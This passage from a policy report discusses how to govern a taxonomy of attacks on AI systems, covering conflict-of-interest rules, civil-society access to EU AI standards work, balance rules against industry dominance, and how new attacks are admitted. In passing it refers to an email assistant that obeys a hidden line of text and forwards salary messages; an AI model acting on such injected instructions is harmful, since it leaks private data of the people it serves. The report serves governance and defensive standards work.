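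The bans on outside control and contingent payment apply here with little change. A security vendor shouldn't own the host, and nobody should earn a bonus for getting a category into the list. The answer to AEF-1's question about current employment should have a different consequence here, because committees deliberately admit company staff. Those members openly represent their employers, and balance rules can limit their votes. The danger is a member who is counted as an academic but owns shares in a developer.

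AEF-1's conditions on testing time and access to models mostly don't apply here, because an editor can define indirect prompt injection without testing an unreleased model. But a host that depends on developers for incident reports still faces pressure to stay on good terms with them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests another safeguard.

The September 2026 paper points out that rotating evaluators who work inside labs can reduce the bias that comes from familiarity. Fixed terms of perhaps four years would do the same for editors, provided the terms don't all end together.

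### A model rule and one committee member

The rule below applies to editors and to committee members who sit as independents. Its 48-month period comes from *PNAS*, and its limit on voting comes from the heart specialists. The other numbers are judgements that a committee could change.

| Interest | What the member discloses | Effect on a related item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment or consulting | Everything in the past 48 months | No vote during the work or for 12 months afterwards |
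| Shares and options | Holdings of the member, partner and dependants, and known holdings of other close relatives | No vote while the member, partner or a dependant holds them; shares given to a relative in the past 48 months count as the member's own |
| Job talks | Every approach about a specific post | No vote during talks or for six months afterwards; an approach declined at once has no effect |
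| Research money and free model use | Everything in the past 48 months | No vote if one company supplies more than a tenth of the member's research budget |
| Donors | Main donors to the member's employer, and their known AI holdings | Disclosure only, unless one donor with such holdings pays more than half of the member's salary |

An item is related to a company if it would change what that company, or a competitor, has to test, report or fix. Members who can't vote may present evidence and answer questions, but they don't draft the wording and they leave before the vote. An officer with no ties to the AI industry decides doubtful cases and publishes the reasons. If too few independent members remain, the officer calls in alternates.

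Suppose Mara Lind, a university security researcher, holds an academic seat. She left Postline, a fictional maker of email assistants, 14 months ago and still holds stock options in it. Her brother bought shares in a company that sells filters for outgoing mail. A third of her salary comes from a foundation whose founder owns a large stake in an AI developer.

In May the committee considers whether to count a leak as an incident if no attacker caused it, such as the salary figures that went to the wrong Sam. Including such leaks would raise Postline's incident count, so Lind can't vote because she holds options in the company. Her former job there no longer prevents her from voting, because she left more than 12 months ago. She discloses her brother's shares and the founder's stake, but neither affects whether she can vote. She explains how an assistant chooses between two contacts with the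 same name, which nobody else in the room knows in such detail, and then leaves. At the same meeting she votes on a new entry about tampering with medical images, which has nothing to do with Postline or its competitors.

Lind gets rid of her options in September. In October she spends two weeks discussing a job with one of Postline's rivals, then turns it down. She could truthfully answer "No" to AEF-1's employment question throughout. Under the model rule, she can't vote in November on how severely to rate hidden-text attacks, and she can't vote on email assistants again until late April.

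In May, another maker of email assistants calls Lind with a job offer, a week before a vote that the company expects to lose. Lind declines during the call, reports it and still votes. If every job offer disqualified a member, a company could remove its critics from the committee by making them offers.

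## Admitting academics, civil society and companies to the drafting

Conflict-of-interest rules like the ones that kept Mara Lind from voting apply only to people who already have a seat. A consumer association without a seat might want the taxonomy to count leaks that no attacker caused, such as the salary figures sent to the wrong Sam. It could comment on a government draft, contribute to an open project, join a national committee or apply to an international one. European law also guarantees four organisations access to the drafting and lets the EU pay them for the work.

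### Commenting on a NIST draft

The association has 39 days to comment on the November draft of NIST's taxonomy, and it can do so without joining anything or paying. It can see the draft but not the authors' discussions, it has no vote, and NIST doesn't have to explain itself if the comment changes nothing. Because the taxonomy covers only attacks, the association would also have to argue for a wider scope. It should offer replacement wording and a documented case, which an editor can use more easily than a general complaint.

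The Information Quality Act, a US law from 2000, provides a narrow form of appeal. It requires federal agencies to let affected people request corrections to published information and appeal within the agency if it refuses. This procedure suits factual errors, such as a wrong description of an attack, better than disagreements about what the taxonomy should cover.

### Contributing to OWASP or ATLAS

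Outsiders can propose changes to OWASP's list between editions through its public repository. Under lazy consensus, a single objection, even from a newcomer, is enough to hold up a proposal, but only insiders have binding votes.

People who submit techniques, case studies or incidents to ATLAS have no vote, and they can see what MITRE has published but not how its editors decide. This route suits an academic who can demonstrate a new attack, but not the consumer association, because its wrong-Sam case fits OWASP's list better.

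Someone who loses an argument over a draft at OWASP or MITRE can publish a rival version, but a hospital's contract will probably still cite the original.

### A seat on a national committee

An association takes part in standards work at ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC through its country's mirror committee, where it can read drafts and argue over how the country should vote. The national body can also nominate someone from the association as an expert in the working group that writes the text, according to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report for a European Commission forum by ECOS, an environmental coalition that follows standards work.

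A place in the working group gives more influence than a seat on a national committee, because experts propose wording there before any country votes on it. Persuading one national committee isn't enough either. In CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation for committee officers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) pointed out that the two bodies have 34 national members and that it doesn't have an expert for each. Under the ISO/IEC rules, only national bodies can appeal, so a dissatisfied member must persuade the same national committee that may have just rejected its view.

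Admission varies by country. Some national bodies charge for a committee seat, while Britain's BSI doesn't. According to ECOS, 57 per cent of Europe's national bodies permanently include small firms and civil society in their governing or advisory structures, and 27 per cent have no such arrangement. Those figures don't show who sits on the committees that discuss AI.

People without a seat can still comment on a European draft during its public consultation, called the Enquiry. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can comment through the national body, though some countries close their consultations early.

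### Liaison status without a vote

An international or regional organisation can apply to ISO or IEC for liaison status. It must apply to each committee separately, and the committee's national members vote on the application. ECOS found that the rules set no deadline for this vote, so an applicant can miss the chance to comment on a draft while it waits. Some committees have rejected applications from ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms. A successful applicant can contribute to the technical work and comment on drafts, but it can't vote or appeal.

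European groups still apply for ISO/IEC liaison status because Europe adopts so many international texts. In June 2023, 34 per cent of CEN's standards and 74 per cent of CENELEC's came from ISO or IEC. ISO also leads the work on one of JTC 21's texts, which covers the logs that AI systems keep. In the email case, such a log could show that the assistant read the hidden line just before it forwarded the salary messages. A consumer group can comment on the text during the European Enquiry, but without liaison status it can't attend the ISO/IEC meeting that decides what to do with the comment.

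### Four organisations with public money

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, requires European standards bodies to help small firms and public-interest groups take part. Annex III sets the criteria EU organisations must meet to receive public money for this. Four of these organisations follow AI: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small firms.

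Annex III organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, without asking permission. They see working documents, propose text on the same terms as other experts, and comment during both the Enquiry and the Formal Vote, the final ballot. They can't vote, but they can submit a favourable or unfavourable Opinion, which voters see during the ballot but which doesn't affect the count. ETUC described the Opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and rarely uses it. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, but an Annex III organisation can only ask one of them to do so.

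The European Commission reported in February 2026 that it gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and SBS €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. These sums cover all their standards work. ETUC, for example, has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff and 14 to 17 experts, who also follow standards on hairdressers' gloves, wind turbines and emergency stops.

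Even with those budgets, SBS and ETUC hold leading posts in JTC 21. SBS convenes Working Group 2, which is writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the checks that show whether a system meets the law). ETUC leads the Inclusiveness Task Group, with a co-chair from ANEC. A convenor runs the meetings but should stay neutral, so SBS can more easily make sure small firms are heard than secure the result they want. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

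SBS and ETUC started the Inclusiveness Task Group in January 2023. The group meets monthly, has surveyed JTC 21's participants and helps produce ETUC's free newsletter, which lists the drafts open for comment. But the survey results and the group's proposals for widening participation are on a platform that requires a login, so the people it hopes to attract can't read them.

Annex III has no category for academics or human rights groups. Some such groups take part anyway, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Members of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting as part of national delegations. An academic would usually need a national nomination too, and an employer willing to allow time for the work.

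### What keeps people out

*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a report for the British research institute the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on interviews with JTC 21 experts and civil society organisations. Most of the experts described prohibitive barriers for civil society, including the time required, the complexity and opacity of the process, and the dominance of industry. The sample was small, partly because JTC 21 generally doesn't publish its experts' names.

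The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, which covered all kinds of European standards, gives similar reasons. According to the Commission's summary, the Annex III organisations now do more technical work but still struggle with long projects, high costs, the governance of standards bodies, and a lack of awareness and skills. The Commission also found that EU funding offsets most of their costs. But ETUC considers whether it can afford several years of work before it joins a committee. It spends nothing on the committees it turns down, so its accounts won't show what it had to give up.

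Companies can expect a financial return on what they spend on committee work, but non-profits cannot. The maker of an email assistant can treat an engineer's time as an investment, because it will have to meet the standard to sell its product. A consumer association that spends the same amount earns nothing from a better definition. ETUC calls this business model "pay to play".

Confidentiality rules make outsiders less effective even after they are admitted to the drafting. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the organisations involved in the work. Their code of conduct also tells participants not to reveal other people's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. These rules let an engineer criticise an employer's preferred wording without the criticism appearing in the press. But they also prevent a researcher from posting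 a draft definition to ask colleagues whether it makes sense, and an association from showing its members the text it opposes. The European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), has pressed for more openness.

Open admission can slow the work. Slides that the Council of the EU published in 2025 list JTC 21's difficulties, including the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. ETUC reports that Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise largely explained its delays. AFNOR, the French national standards body, is preparing training for current and future members, which seems a better remedy than admitting fewer people.

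Galvagna proposes opening Annex III to more kinds of organisation, giving more grants to individual experts from civil society, and funding a central hub to support them. But she doubts that wider participation would settle the legal and political questions that the AI Act leaves open. A committee that admitted the consumer association could improve its definition of an accidental leak, but it would still have no authority to decide whether the law should require companies to report such leaks.

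### The October 2025 drafting decision

JTC 21's working groups normally finish a draft by consensus before it goes to the Enquiry and then the Formal Vote. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for six of the most delayed drafts. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active. The working groups would receive each finished draft for information and final comments before the Enquiry. If the Enquiry ballot was positive, the standard could skip the Formal Vote.

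The boards wanted the standards by the end of 2026, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply that August. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the Annex III organisations.

A week later, the leaders of several standards projects, who were already running the drafting, asked for a return to consensus, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They objected to having handpicked experts finish the texts, arguing that this violated the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary of the dispute.

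For outsiders, the treatment of comments may have mattered more than the size of the drafting group. If a standard skipped the Formal Vote, JTC 21 would address the Enquiry comments only in the next version. Even if a consumer association found an error and convinced everyone of it, the published standard would still contain the error. The association would also lose the chance to comment during the Formal Vote, and ANEC would lose its second Opinion. Restricting the drafting group to active experts favoured organisations that already had the resources to be active.

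Avoiding delay and keeping the drafting group small do not justify leaving known errors in a published text. The boards were right that delay is harmful, since companies and the public have no legal certainty while a standard is still in draft. A small group can also write more clearly than a large one.

JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account, according to the November issue of ETUC's newsletter. The timetable presented later that month strictly limited the time for resolving comments and scheduled two trustworthiness drafts for Enquiry in January and February 2026. Working Group 2 had also set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks to finish its risk management standard sooner, and planned to resume them in 2026.

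The decision also led the international committee to pause its parallel work with JTC 21, according to *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*, a Center for Cybersecurity Policy commentary that is strongly critical of the Commission.

The deadline that had caused the hurry was later postponed. On 19 November 2025, about five weeks after the boards met, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the late standards as a key factor in the postponement. The extra time weakened the case for skipping the Formal Vote, although in October the boards could not have counted on a delay.

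The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to write a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, but the Parliament and the Council still have to consider it. ANEC supports revising the law but insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, according to CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. Achieving both aims will require paying small organisations to read drafts and attend meetings at the faster pace.

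A taxonomy host also needs a fast procedure for adding new attacks, because a full committee takes too long. The host could let a small group publish a provisional entry that expires after six months unless the committee approves it. The committee would have to resolve every substantive comment before making the entry permanent.

### Independent chairs for the code of practice

The EU used a different method for its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to what the AI Act requires from developers of models with many uses. Independent experts chaired the process and were responsible for the text, while participants commented on successive drafts. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the process involved more than a thousand stakeholders from industry, academia and civil society over nine months. The final code came out in July 2025.

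JTC 21 has been much slower. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, and by February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The code was faster to draft partly because it lets developers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate and justify their choices, and a text that leaves such choices open is easier to finish.

Near the end of the drafting, critics complained that several leading US developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat the complaint, but they aren't an independent source for it because they cite an article that Oueslati co-wrote. The AI Act gives developers a leading role in drafting such codes and gives academics and civil society a supporting one. By the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 developers had signed the code but Meta had refused, so any privileged access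 didn't satisfy every developer that might have had it.

Some separate meetings with developers are useful, because developers know best whether a test will run on their models. The meetings become unfair when other participants can't find out what the developers asked for. After each private meeting, the chairs of a taxonomy project could publish a short note giving any wording that a company proposed and what the chairs did with it. A host could also appoint two co-chairs, one commercial and one non-commercial. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected such a pair in November.

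### A checklist for access and influence

A host can meet every condition in the middle column below and still ignore outsiders, so the right-hand column lists what to look for in its records. The six-week period is a suggestion.

| Stage | Formal access | Evidence of influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Outsiders can get the draft for free | They get it when members do and have at least six weeks to respond |
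| Joining | Academics and civil society can hold seats | They attend most meetings, and the host pays those who couldn't otherwise afford the time |
| Commenting | Anyone can submit a comment or a new attack | The host publishes the share of outside comments it accepts, with reasons for rejecting the rest |
| Drafting | Outsiders can join the group that writes the text | Some of their wording reaches the final edition |
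| Deciding | Outsiders can vote or submit an opinion | An unfavourable opinion gets a written answer before publication |
| Appealing | The host publishes an appeal procedure | People who took no part in the decision hear the appeal, and some appeals succeed |

The share of accepted comments is probably the most useful of these measures, but a host should report it separately for general, technical and editorial comments, the three types on ISO's comment form. A combined figure can hide how often the host rejects comments on substance. Suppose a host accepts 120 of 200 comments from outsiders (60 per cent) and 150 of 300 from companies (50 per cent). If 110 of the outsiders' comments and 50 of the companies' only corrected spelling, and the host accepted all of those, then it accepted 10 of the outsiders' other 90 comments (11 per cent) and 100 of the companies' other 250 (40 per cent).

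If a committee accepts a larger share of comments from companies than from civil society, that doesn't by itself prove unfair treatment, because the companies may have written better comments. Readers can judge from the committee's published reasons. If the committee rejects a consumer association's proposal because accidents belong in a separate register, the association can reply that no such register exists. If the committee writes only "not agreed", the association can't tell whether to bring more evidence, change its wording or appeal.

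## Setting balance rules and checking for industry dominance

A committee whose members mostly work for companies can favour those companies even if it gives a reason for every comment it rejects. Standards bodies use balance rules to prevent this. Some of these rules are based on the number of seats and others on the number of countries, but a company with enough money can gain extra influence without breaking any of them.

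### The rules in force

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the broadest rule. In 2000, its committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Under the impartiality principle, the standard-setting process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions (reprinted in WTO, 2017).

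The principles have some force because WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, and the principles help determine which texts qualify. But only governments can bring a WTO dispute, and the principles don't limit how many seats one industry may hold. The transparency principle covers work programmes, drafts and final texts, but doesn't mention who employs their writers. According to the European Commission, its cooperation agreement with CEN, CENELEC and ETSI repeats the principles of openness and transparency, so JTC 21 should respect them too.

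The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, defines dominance in its *Essential Requirements* as authority or influence, gained through "superior leverage, strength, or representation", that excludes fair consideration of other viewpoints. By this definition a minority can dominate a committee, but ANSI's criteria for balance are based only on the number of seats. No interest category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that votes on a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee.

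ANSI calls these the historical criteria and can approve a different formula. A committee that fails to meet them has to look for members from the missing groups. ANSI doesn't require a test for dominance unless someone directly affected by the standard complains in writing, so a committee that has driven its critics away may never be tested.

An attack taxonomy could fall under either limit. Most prompt injections threaten data rather than lives, but the taxonomy's definition of prompt injection would also cover an attack on an AI system that sets drug doses. A host should therefore choose the one-third limit.

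CEN and ISO expect their national members to consult everyone with an interest, but don't cap any industry's share of seats. They rely instead on voting by national body, with one vote per country at ISO and more weight for larger countries in CEN's formal votes. A country can't win by sending more engineers than anyone else, but a company can still work through several countries at once.

### How one company can count several times

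Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. According to its *Bias baked in*, participants at a JTC 21 meeting learn only a speaker's name and country. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. Interviewees suggested that large corporations hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

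A company with branches in several countries can also join the national body in each. One anonymous expert heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that experts had defended comments by colleagues from the same company who represented other countries. These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

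None of the three rules deals well with undisclosed ties to a supplier. The WTO principles forbid favouring a supplier, but other members can't object if they don't know the supplier is involved. ANSI's criteria would count a consultant with an undisclosed client under whatever category the consultant claimed. Voting by national body counts seven colleagues in different delegations as representatives of seven separate countries.

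The company still has to persuade each national committee, where one employee is only one voice, but it may not need to persuade many. In an ISO ballot with 30 votes, eight votes against defeat a draft because they exceed a quarter of the total. A company with strong allies in eight countries could therefore block a definition that the other 22 wanted.

The choice of categories can also defeat a balance rule. Suppose makers of email assistants, sellers of security software and cloud companies each hold a third of a committee's seats. No category exceeds one-third, but every member comes from a company that sells technology, and nobody represents the employees whose salaries leaked.

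### Corporate Europe Observatory's count of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and included people whom others described as members. It added a few names from other sources, such as conference speaker profiles. It published the resulting list of 143 people in January 2025.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
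| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| No published breakdown | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together had 78 people, or 55 per cent, which became the headline figure. Companies alone had 38 per cent, so industry held a majority only if consultants are counted as representatives of business. That is reasonable for a consultant paid by a software company, but less so for one who advises a health ministry.

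Large American technology companies made up a smaller part of the list than the report's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*, suggests. About 13 people, nearly a quarter of the company representatives, came from US corporations, roughly as many as came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. The claim that a few large companies dominate JTC 21 is based mainly on the interviews and on who holds the leading posts.

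The national figures are more reliable because they come from membership information on the committees themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the share of experts representing corporate interests at 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the UK and 58 per cent in the Netherlands. Civil society accounted for 4 per cent of the French committee's members and two of the British committee's 89. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21.

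### Why a later survey found the opposite

The day before the campaigners published, the European Commission had given them a larger total. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that more than 200 experts had registered with JTC 21. The Commission had no official breakdown, but it acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

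The Inclusiveness Task Group then surveyed JTC 21 in March 2025. According to ETUC, it asked participants for their country, gender, past experience and the interest they represented. In February 2026 the European Commission cited the results when it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission didn't explain how this fitted with its earlier statement.

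The people missing from the LinkedIn list could account for the difference. If exactly 200 people had registered, including all 143 on the list, the industry share could be anywhere from 39 to 67.5 per cent. The lower figure (78 of 200) applies if none of the other 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and the higher (135 of 200) if all of them did. The range widens if more than 200 had registered.

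Industry would be a minority of the 200 only if no more than 21 of the missing 57 came from companies or consultancies. That is 37 per cent, compared with 55 per cent of the people on the list. Such a gap is plausible, because a consultant can win clients by advertising committee work on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume such a bias, but it couldn't confirm every person's membership.

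The survey may have had the opposite bias. Participants described their own interests, and people who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer. The Commission gave no response rate.

The word "independents" could explain the disagreement even if no one is missing. If all 24 consultants on the LinkedIn list had called themselves independent, companies would have made up 38 per cent of the list and everyone else 62 per cent. Both headlines would then be consistent with the same 143 people. This seems the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require the survey's unpublished answers.

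The Commission also could not settle the question from JTC 21's membership list, which records the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about this secrecy led to suggestions for more transparency but no finding of maladministration. Adding fields to the registration form for each expert's employer and whoever pays for the work would do more to resolve the dispute than another survey.

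### What a one-third limit would require

ANSI's limit doesn't apply to JTC 21, but to meet it, the committee would have to add 19 people from outside industry. The list would then have 162 people, and the 54 company members would be one-third of it. If the consultants also counted as industry, the industry total would be 78, so the list would have to grow to 234 people, which means adding 91. That is seven times the number of civil society members on the list, and far more than the current public grants for such seats could support.

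Removing people would be easier but would waste expertise. If everyone else stayed, JTC 21 would have to remove ten company members, or 46 if the limit also covered consultants.

A committee that votes by member could keep all its members and weight their votes instead. If the 65 people outside industry had one vote each, the 78 from companies and consultancies would share 32.5 votes, a third of the total, or about 0.42 each. Industry engineers could still explain how an attack works, and only their voting power would be limited. But weighting votes would give members more reason to hide an employer, because a consultant who passed as independent would have more than twice the vote of an engineer who disclosed theirs.

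### Drafters and voters

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the people who can take part in writing JTC 21's standards, but only national bodies vote on the final text. In its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), ISO/IEC JTC 1, the international joint committee above SC 42, reports more than 4,500 experts and 47 national bodies, or about 96 experts per national body.

The figures for mirror committees are a better guide to votes, but they cover only three of CEN and CENELEC's 34 countries and can't show how a committee reached its position. A delegation head who works for Microsoft must present the position that the national committee agreed on. The head still has some discretion, one JTC 21 expert explained, because a delegation head can abstain in a way that leads others to object.

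A full membership list would still overstate how many people do the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. If three of those five worked for developers, most of the writers would be developers' employees, even with a balanced list of 100 members.

Editors have particular influence because others usually amend their text instead of starting again. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC texts, and six of the seven worked for companies.

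The companies with the most drafters didn't always win. American interests and large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, as its quality management standard for the AI Act. Other experts objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. They agreed to review it line by line and to depart from it where European law required.

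The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it considers risks to the organisation rather than to people's health, safety and rights. A separate European text, EN 18286, has since become the first harmonised standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

This is good evidence that heavy industry participation doesn't always amount to dominance. It is weaker evidence that JTC 21 can protect itself, because the Commission could have refused to cite the industry's preferred text. The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. A voluntary taxonomy has no outside authority to reject a bad definition, so it needs stronger rules of its own.

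### The steel companies' 230 recruits

The best-known case of a packed standards vote concerned pipes for electrical wiring. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association met to approve the next edition of its electrical code, which many state and local governments routinely adopted as law. An expert panel had approved plastic pipe, a cheaper alternative to steel, but the proposal still needed a simple majority of the members at the meeting.

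Makers of steel pipe and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest maker, brought 155 of them, including sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel group paid more than $100,000 for fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

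Indian Head, which made plastic pipe, appealed to the association's board. The board rejected the appeal because the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected Allied Tube's argument that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits. The Court's main reason was that companies with a financial interest in a private standard had exercised the power to decide it.

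If all 230 recruits voted, they cast 29 per cent of the 784 votes, which is below a one-third limit but was enough to decide the result. Without them, the proposal would have passed by 390 votes to 164. A host can repeat this calculation after any close vote by leaving out members who joined in the previous six months. The association now requires at least 180 days of membership before a person can vote at its technical meeting.

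### Sweden's annulled vote

A Swedish committee had a similar problem in August 2007, when it decided how Sweden would vote on Office Open XML, a format for office documents that Microsoft wanted to make an international standard. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before the meeting. The committee backed the format by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions. If newcomers cast 20 of the 25 votes in favour, the earlier members opposed it by six votes to five.

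A Microsoft employee had emailed partners to offer marketing support if they joined and voted in favour. Microsoft acknowledged the email and said the employee had made a mistake and withdrawn the offer. SIS, the Swedish standards institute, annulled the result within days, citing only that one company had voted more than once. It had no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

The format failed the international ballot that September, partly because 18 of the 69 national votes cast (26 per cent) were against it. It passed in 2008 after revisions. Voting by country therefore limited the effect of one packed committee, but it might not have if committees in several countries had been packed.

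In both disputes, recruiting new voters didn't in itself break the rules. Both also set producers against each other. Steel companies blocked a plastic pipe, and IBM was among the leading opponents of Microsoft's format. A cap on the "producer" category groups these rivals together as if they had the same interests. A host also has to watch for a single company, or a group with one product to protect, gaining power within its category.

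In 2006 the engineering association IEEE suspended a working group on mobile broadband after complaints about dominance and members' undisclosed ties to companies. IEEE later gave each organisation one vote in that group, regardless of how many people the organisation sent. It also requires participants to disclose any organisation that pays for or materially supports their participation, including employers and consultants' clients.

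### The case for heavy industry participation

Besides their knowledge of attacks, companies have a claim to seats because, as the Commission points out, they are the main users of harmonised standards and rely on them for legal certainty. The Commission refused to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a sound objection to banning such people, but it doesn't apply to disclosure or a limit on votes.

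Companies also supply most of the labour. Jan Ellsberger, who heads ETSI, told Euronews that the more industry commits, the faster standards are developed (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). If the volunteers from email companies left a taxonomy committee, a small editorial staff might need months to describe an attack that those volunteers could reproduce in an afternoon.

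The European system has produced useful results with industry in the majority. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for reform and considers the system poorly equipped for AI risks, but it also counts more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades and says they help keep harmful products off the market. Most of those standards concerned physical products, where a manufacturer that agreed to a weak standard might later face injured customers. A company that keeps accidental leaks out of the incident statistics has less to fear, because the people affected may never learn why their data leaked.

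A high industry share should therefore prompt a closer look at a committee's decisions, but it isn't proof of dominance. ANSI's definition suggests a better test, which is whether other viewpoints got fair consideration. A committee with 60 per cent company members that adopts a researcher's definition over the companies' objections shows less sign of dominance than one with 30 per cent company members where the independent members never win a disputed point.

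### A rule for a taxonomy committee

A taxonomy host could combine three limits. Each organisation would have one vote, which it would share with anyone it pays to take part. No interest category would have more than one-third of the votes. Companies that sell AI systems or security products would together have less than half of the votes, since both groups have a commercial interest in what counts as an attack.

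Suppose a committee has 18 votes: five for developers, three for security vendors, four for organisations that use AI, three for academics and three for civil society. The sellers, meaning developers and vendors, have eight votes, or 44 per cent. The host then learns that a consultant with one of the user votes works mainly for a developer. If that developer already has a vote, the consultant loses theirs, and sellers have eight of 17 votes, or 47 per cent. If it doesn't, the consultant's vote counts as a developer vote. Developers then have six votes, exactly one-third, but sellers have nine of 18, or half. In that case, the host has to add at least one member from outside the industry before the next vote. Adding one lowers the sellers' share to 47 per cent.

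The limits should also apply to the members who take part in a vote. If all eight sellers attend but only four of the other ten members do, sellers cast two-thirds of the votes. The chair should then postpone the decision or let absent members vote in writing.

### Warning signs and remedies

In 2024, JTC 21's task group planned to propose indicators that working groups could use to evaluate their own inclusiveness, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024). Indicators are a good idea, but a dominated group is a poor judge of its own behaviour. Someone outside the committee should run the checks below once a year and after any close vote, even if nobody has complained. The numbers in the checks are suggestions, except for the 180-day figure, which comes from the fire association.

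| Warning sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| Membership rises by more than a tenth in the three months before a disputed vote | New members can speak at once but can't vote for 180 days |
| Members from different countries or firms submit nearly identical comments | Each discloses who pays for the work, and comments with the same payer count as one |
| Many members call themselves independent or consultants | The host assigns them to the category of their main client and publishes the totals |
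| One company's staff lead two or more delegations or edit several texts | One leading post per company, and a co-editor from another category |
| A few people from one category write most of the text | The host pays outside drafters and publishes the source of each first draft |
| Attendance is much less balanced than the membership list | The limits apply to votes cast, and the chair postpones decisions that breach them |
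| One category loses nearly every disputed vote over a year | An outside reviewer reads the reasons and can send a decision back |
| The result changes when the host leaves out the newest members or one company's allies | The committee votes again after a new round of comments |

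## Deciding which attacks and test scenarios go in

Rules for balancing a committee's votes don't specify what evidence a new attack needs, so a committee can follow them perfectly and still produce a poor taxonomy. MITRE's editors look for proof that an attack works, while OWASP's volunteers rank risks mostly by vote. People who maintain scenario libraries must also deal with tests losing much of their value once developers have seen them.

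### Proposing an attack

MITRE gives its most detailed instructions for ATT&CK, its older and more general catalogue. On its *Contribute* page, MITRE asks anyone proposing a technique to describe the behaviour, cite evidence that real attackers have used it, name the closest existing entries and explain how the proposed technique differs from them. MITRE uses many proposals to strengthen existing entries rather than create new ones.

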